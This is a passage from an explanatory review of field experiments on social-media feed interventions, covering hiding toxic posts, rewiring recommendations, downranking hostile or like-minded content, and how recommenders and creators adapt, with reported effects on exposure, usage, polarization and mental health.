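The 20% of users whose feeds had been most toxic saw 49% fewer toxic posts than similar users in the comparison group, who saw 38 a month. The 20% whose feeds had been least toxic saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, because the average feed was more toxic than their own. Fabbri and colleagues' method is designed to avoid this side effect, since it only replaces harmful suggestions with neutral ones.

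Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Sharing fell less than viewing because people became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, treated users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment reported spending more time on other platforms than similar users in the control group. Political attitudes didn't differ between the groups, and the survey was large enough to rule out differences of five percentage points.

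The experiment clearly reduced the toxic content the platform showed people, which is the second stage. It couldn't determine whether people consumed less toxic content overall, because nobody recorded what they watched elsewhere.

Kalra estimates that showing every user random posts would cost the platform about 4 million rupees (less than $50,000) in advertising in the first month. This is very little for a platform of that size, but the estimate is based on the number of posts viewed, which fell much less than the time users spent on the app.

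### Hiding toxic posts

Showing random posts changes the whole feed, so Kalra's results can't separate the effect of less toxicity from the effect of a duller feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tried to change only the toxicity. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install an extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them. It hid posts, comments and replies that a classifier predicted more than three in ten people would call toxic. These made up 7% of the total, and hiding them lowered the average toxicity of the text people saw by 73%.

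People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (down 9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites (up 22%). Most of the extra time went to other social media, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

This shift probably didn't cancel the benefit. Judging from the percentages, people normally spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook. If each remaining minute was 73% less toxic, their exposure there fell by the equivalent of 10.7 minutes of ordinary Facebook use. The extra 1.8 minutes elsewhere would need to be about six times as toxic as Facebook to offset that, even ignoring the reductions on Twitter and YouTube. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about the third stage, total consumption, although it could have missed a switch to phones. The researchers could check for such a switch on Twitter, where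 they found that people posted less from their phones too.

A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests why use fell. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. But people seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, so a click doesn't always mean someone is glad to have seen a post. If a platform learns relevance from clicks, the relevance constraint in rewiring will protect some posts that people click on but would rather avoid.

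### Anxiety, depression and loneliness

In a later experiment, hiding toxic posts appeared to harm people's mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on computers. After six weeks with an extension that hid toxic posts, people's symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and symptoms were still higher six weeks later. When the extension hid a similar proportion of posts at random, mental health didn't change, so the disruption to the feed is unlikely to be the cause.

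The researchers mainly attribute the worsening symptoms to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A friend's angry post about an election is toxic, but it also shows what that friend is thinking about. In line with this, symptoms worsened more among people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from large accounts. Symptoms barely changed among people who mainly used Reddit, which is organized around topics instead of friendships.

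If this explanation is right, re-ranking friends' posts is riskier than rewiring "watch next" lists, which mostly suggest strangers' videos. The study is small for such a surprising result and needs repeating. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to open them, and treating posts from friends more leniently than those from influencers and institutions. They don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating.

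### A rewired copy of YouTube

The experiments closest to rewiring took place on a copy of YouTube. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers collected real videos about gun control and the minimum wage, along with YouTube's own recommendations. They pruned and rewired the links to make two versions of the network. Of the four suggestions after each video, two took the same side as that video in the balanced version and three did in the slanted version.

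About 2,500 people took part in each of three experiments. Everyone began with an assigned video and then chose from the suggestions, watching up to five videos.

These choices provide a rare test of the random walk. If people clicked at random, the slanted lists would raise the share of videos on the starting side by about 12 percentage points. The share rose by 12 points among conservatives but by only 6 among liberals, half the predicted increase. The setting made the prediction more likely to hold, because participants couldn't search for videos or follow links from other sites.

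The slanted lists had almost no measurable effect on opinions. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where the lists made two groups slightly more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1: conservatives, by 0.03, and moderates who began with a conservative video, by 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

Whether moderates began with a liberal or a conservative video moved their opinions further apart than the difference between the two kinds of list ever did. A session of about 23 minutes can therefore change opinions, but changing one suggestion in four may not change what people watch enough to have that effect. In a fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences about the minimum wage, some of which grew more extreme. Across all four experiments, which included 8,883 people, the researchers found only minimal changes in attitudes.

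The researchers caution that the results don't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. They chose ordinary policy debates because showing people white nationalist or anti-vaccine videos would have been unethical, so the experiments didn't test the content that rewiring is meant to reduce.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Meta allowed much longer experiments on Facebook itself during the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users. For three months, Facebook moved posts lower in some users' feeds if the posts came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's politics.

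| Share of posts seen | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Posts from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed filled most of the space. People became more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts that remained, much as users in Kalra's study did with toxic posts. The time they spent on Facebook didn't change significantly.

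None of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, changed detectably. Lack of data is unlikely to explain this, because the experiment could detect a change in affective polarization as small as about 0.02 standard deviations.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for the same length of time. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. Their beliefs and opinions didn't measurably change, but they knew less about the news. Removing reshares is a blunt way to reduce misinformation because people share accurate reports too.

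A third experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports no significant change in polarization or political knowledge. Results may differ between platforms. In a later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, cited in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), the ranked feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one.

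### Moving hostile posts up or down

Like-minded sources aren't necessarily hostile. When Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from these sources by about a third, the share of uncivil posts fell by only 11%. If hostility is what polarizes people, the experiment did little to reduce that cause.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) therefore targeted hostile posts directly. Its browser extension sent each post in a person's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, and the extension changed some of their feeds during the last seven days.

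In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure by 91%. People's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, the extension added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. Surveys within the feed showed that people felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Time on the site, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

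Each main result is only just statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostility. Surprisingly, adding about 11 posts a day had as large an effect as moving down 85. Extra exposure may do more harm than reduced exposure does good, but both estimates are so imprecise that this could be due to chance. A week is too short to show whether the change lasts.

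### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on more platforms. They selected three ranking methods through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these methods to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the treatment groups. The sample of 9,386 people included a control group with ordinary feeds.

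| Ranking method | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and expressions of outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
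| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, equal to about two and a half years of its average growth in the United States. It narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The effect is close to the 0.03 standard deviations that Levy found after offering people subscriptions to opposing news outlets.

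The result is encouraging but not secure. It was significant at the 5% level, but the researchers had ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. However, before seeing the data, the researchers planned to combine all five methods, and all five estimates point towards less polarization. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although dropout didn't differ significantly between groups.

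Empathy, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence didn't change. Well-being didn't change either, which conflicts with the finding that hiding toxic posts worsened mental health. However, only one of the five methods specifically moved toxic posts lower in the feed, and it didn't remove them.

People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, so a less hostile feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. People reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the methods that added news or challenged stereotypes.

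### When the recommender learns from the intervention

In most of these experiments, researchers controlled the changed feed throughout. But when a platform changes its own recommender, the recommender learns from how people react to the change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed this process on one of China's largest short-video platforms.

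For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it slightly raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of users, stopping once a user had received one. The change therefore affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user gets a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, they were still spending 3.6% more time on the app at night.

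The researchers call their explanation "forced exploration". A recommender that wrongly predicts someone dislikes celebrity videos rarely shows them any, so it collects no data to correct the prediction. The reminder supplied that data, and the recommender responded by showing more entertainment. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of other users', and anime a 2.5% larger share. The shares for books, cars and civic news were 2.4%, 1.8% and 0.9% smaller, respectively. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

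The increase in use is convincing because the platform assigned users at random, and people who never opened the app late at night showed no effect. Its cause is less certain. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the people it reached must have nearly doubled their late-night use. One clip of under 30 seconds is unlikely to have done this by itself, which supports the idea that the recommender changed. But celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games. Treated users also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, possibly because the recommender had learned to match them better or because the celebrities had worked as advertising for the app.

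Recommenders don't always change what they send in response to an intervention. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, the platforms kept sending the treated group posts just as toxic as everyone else's. One possible reason is that hiding a familiar kind of post gives a recommender less new information than showing someone an unfamiliar kind.

### Rewiring a graph that the platform recomputes

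Rewiring also shows people videos the recommender wouldn't have listed, and their reactions affect later recommendations. In the four-video example, suppose the platform replaces D, the call to harass clinic staff, with B, the interview with a doctor, on the list beside C, the false claim about the vaccine. If C's viewers skip the interview, the recommender counts this as evidence that B is a poor match and may bring D back the next day. If they watch it, the recommender counts this as evidence that B and C share an audience and may move C higher on the list beside B. People watching the interview would then be more likely to see the false claim.

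Even without such reactions, ordinary updates can gradually reduce the benefit. If rewiring halved exposure on the first day and each daily update then removed a tenth of the remaining benefit, the average reduction over 30 days would be only about 16%. A platform could prevent this by rerunning the algorithm after every update, and Gamine is probably fast enough to do so on graphs of the size that Coupette and colleagues tested. But a platform that personalizes every list has no single graph to rewire. Lowering the scores of harmful items within the ranking formula, the reverse of what the Chinese platform did for the sleep reminders, may be simpler because the penalty would still apply after each update. The platform could also leave clicks on the substituted suggestions out of the recommender's training data.

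A live trial of rewiring would need to keep recording recommendations for weeks, as Luo and colleagues did. It might also need a separate recommender for each group, so that the treated group's clicks don't change the comparison group's recommendations.

### What creators would post

Trials on individual users can also miss changes in what people post. Clementson argues that users learn from ranking which messages spread and adjust what they post, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If so, a feed could do serious damage even if experiments find that it hardly changes its readers' beliefs.

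Clementson is right that these trials can't detect whether creators would change what they make. In Kalra's experiment, 1% of users saw 27% fewer toxic posts, so the creators of those posts lost only about 0.27% of their views, too little to make anyone change what they post. If the platform had changed everyone's feed, those creators might have lost about 27%. Kalra treats the small share of users as an advantage because it isolates how viewers respond.

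It is less clear whether the missing effect would help. Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly because politicians, journalists and other creators would adapt to it. The toxicity experiment offers some support, since people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. But these were mostly ordinary users picking up the tone around them. Professionals seeking views might instead learn to phrase the same hostile message politely enough to get past a classifier, or take their audience to another platform.

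A platform could test this by changing the feed only for people who use one language. Most creators in that language would then feel the full effect, and researchers could compare how their posts changed with how posts changed in other languages. The estimate would be much less precise than those from user-level trials, because researchers would be comparing a small number of languages rather than millions of users.
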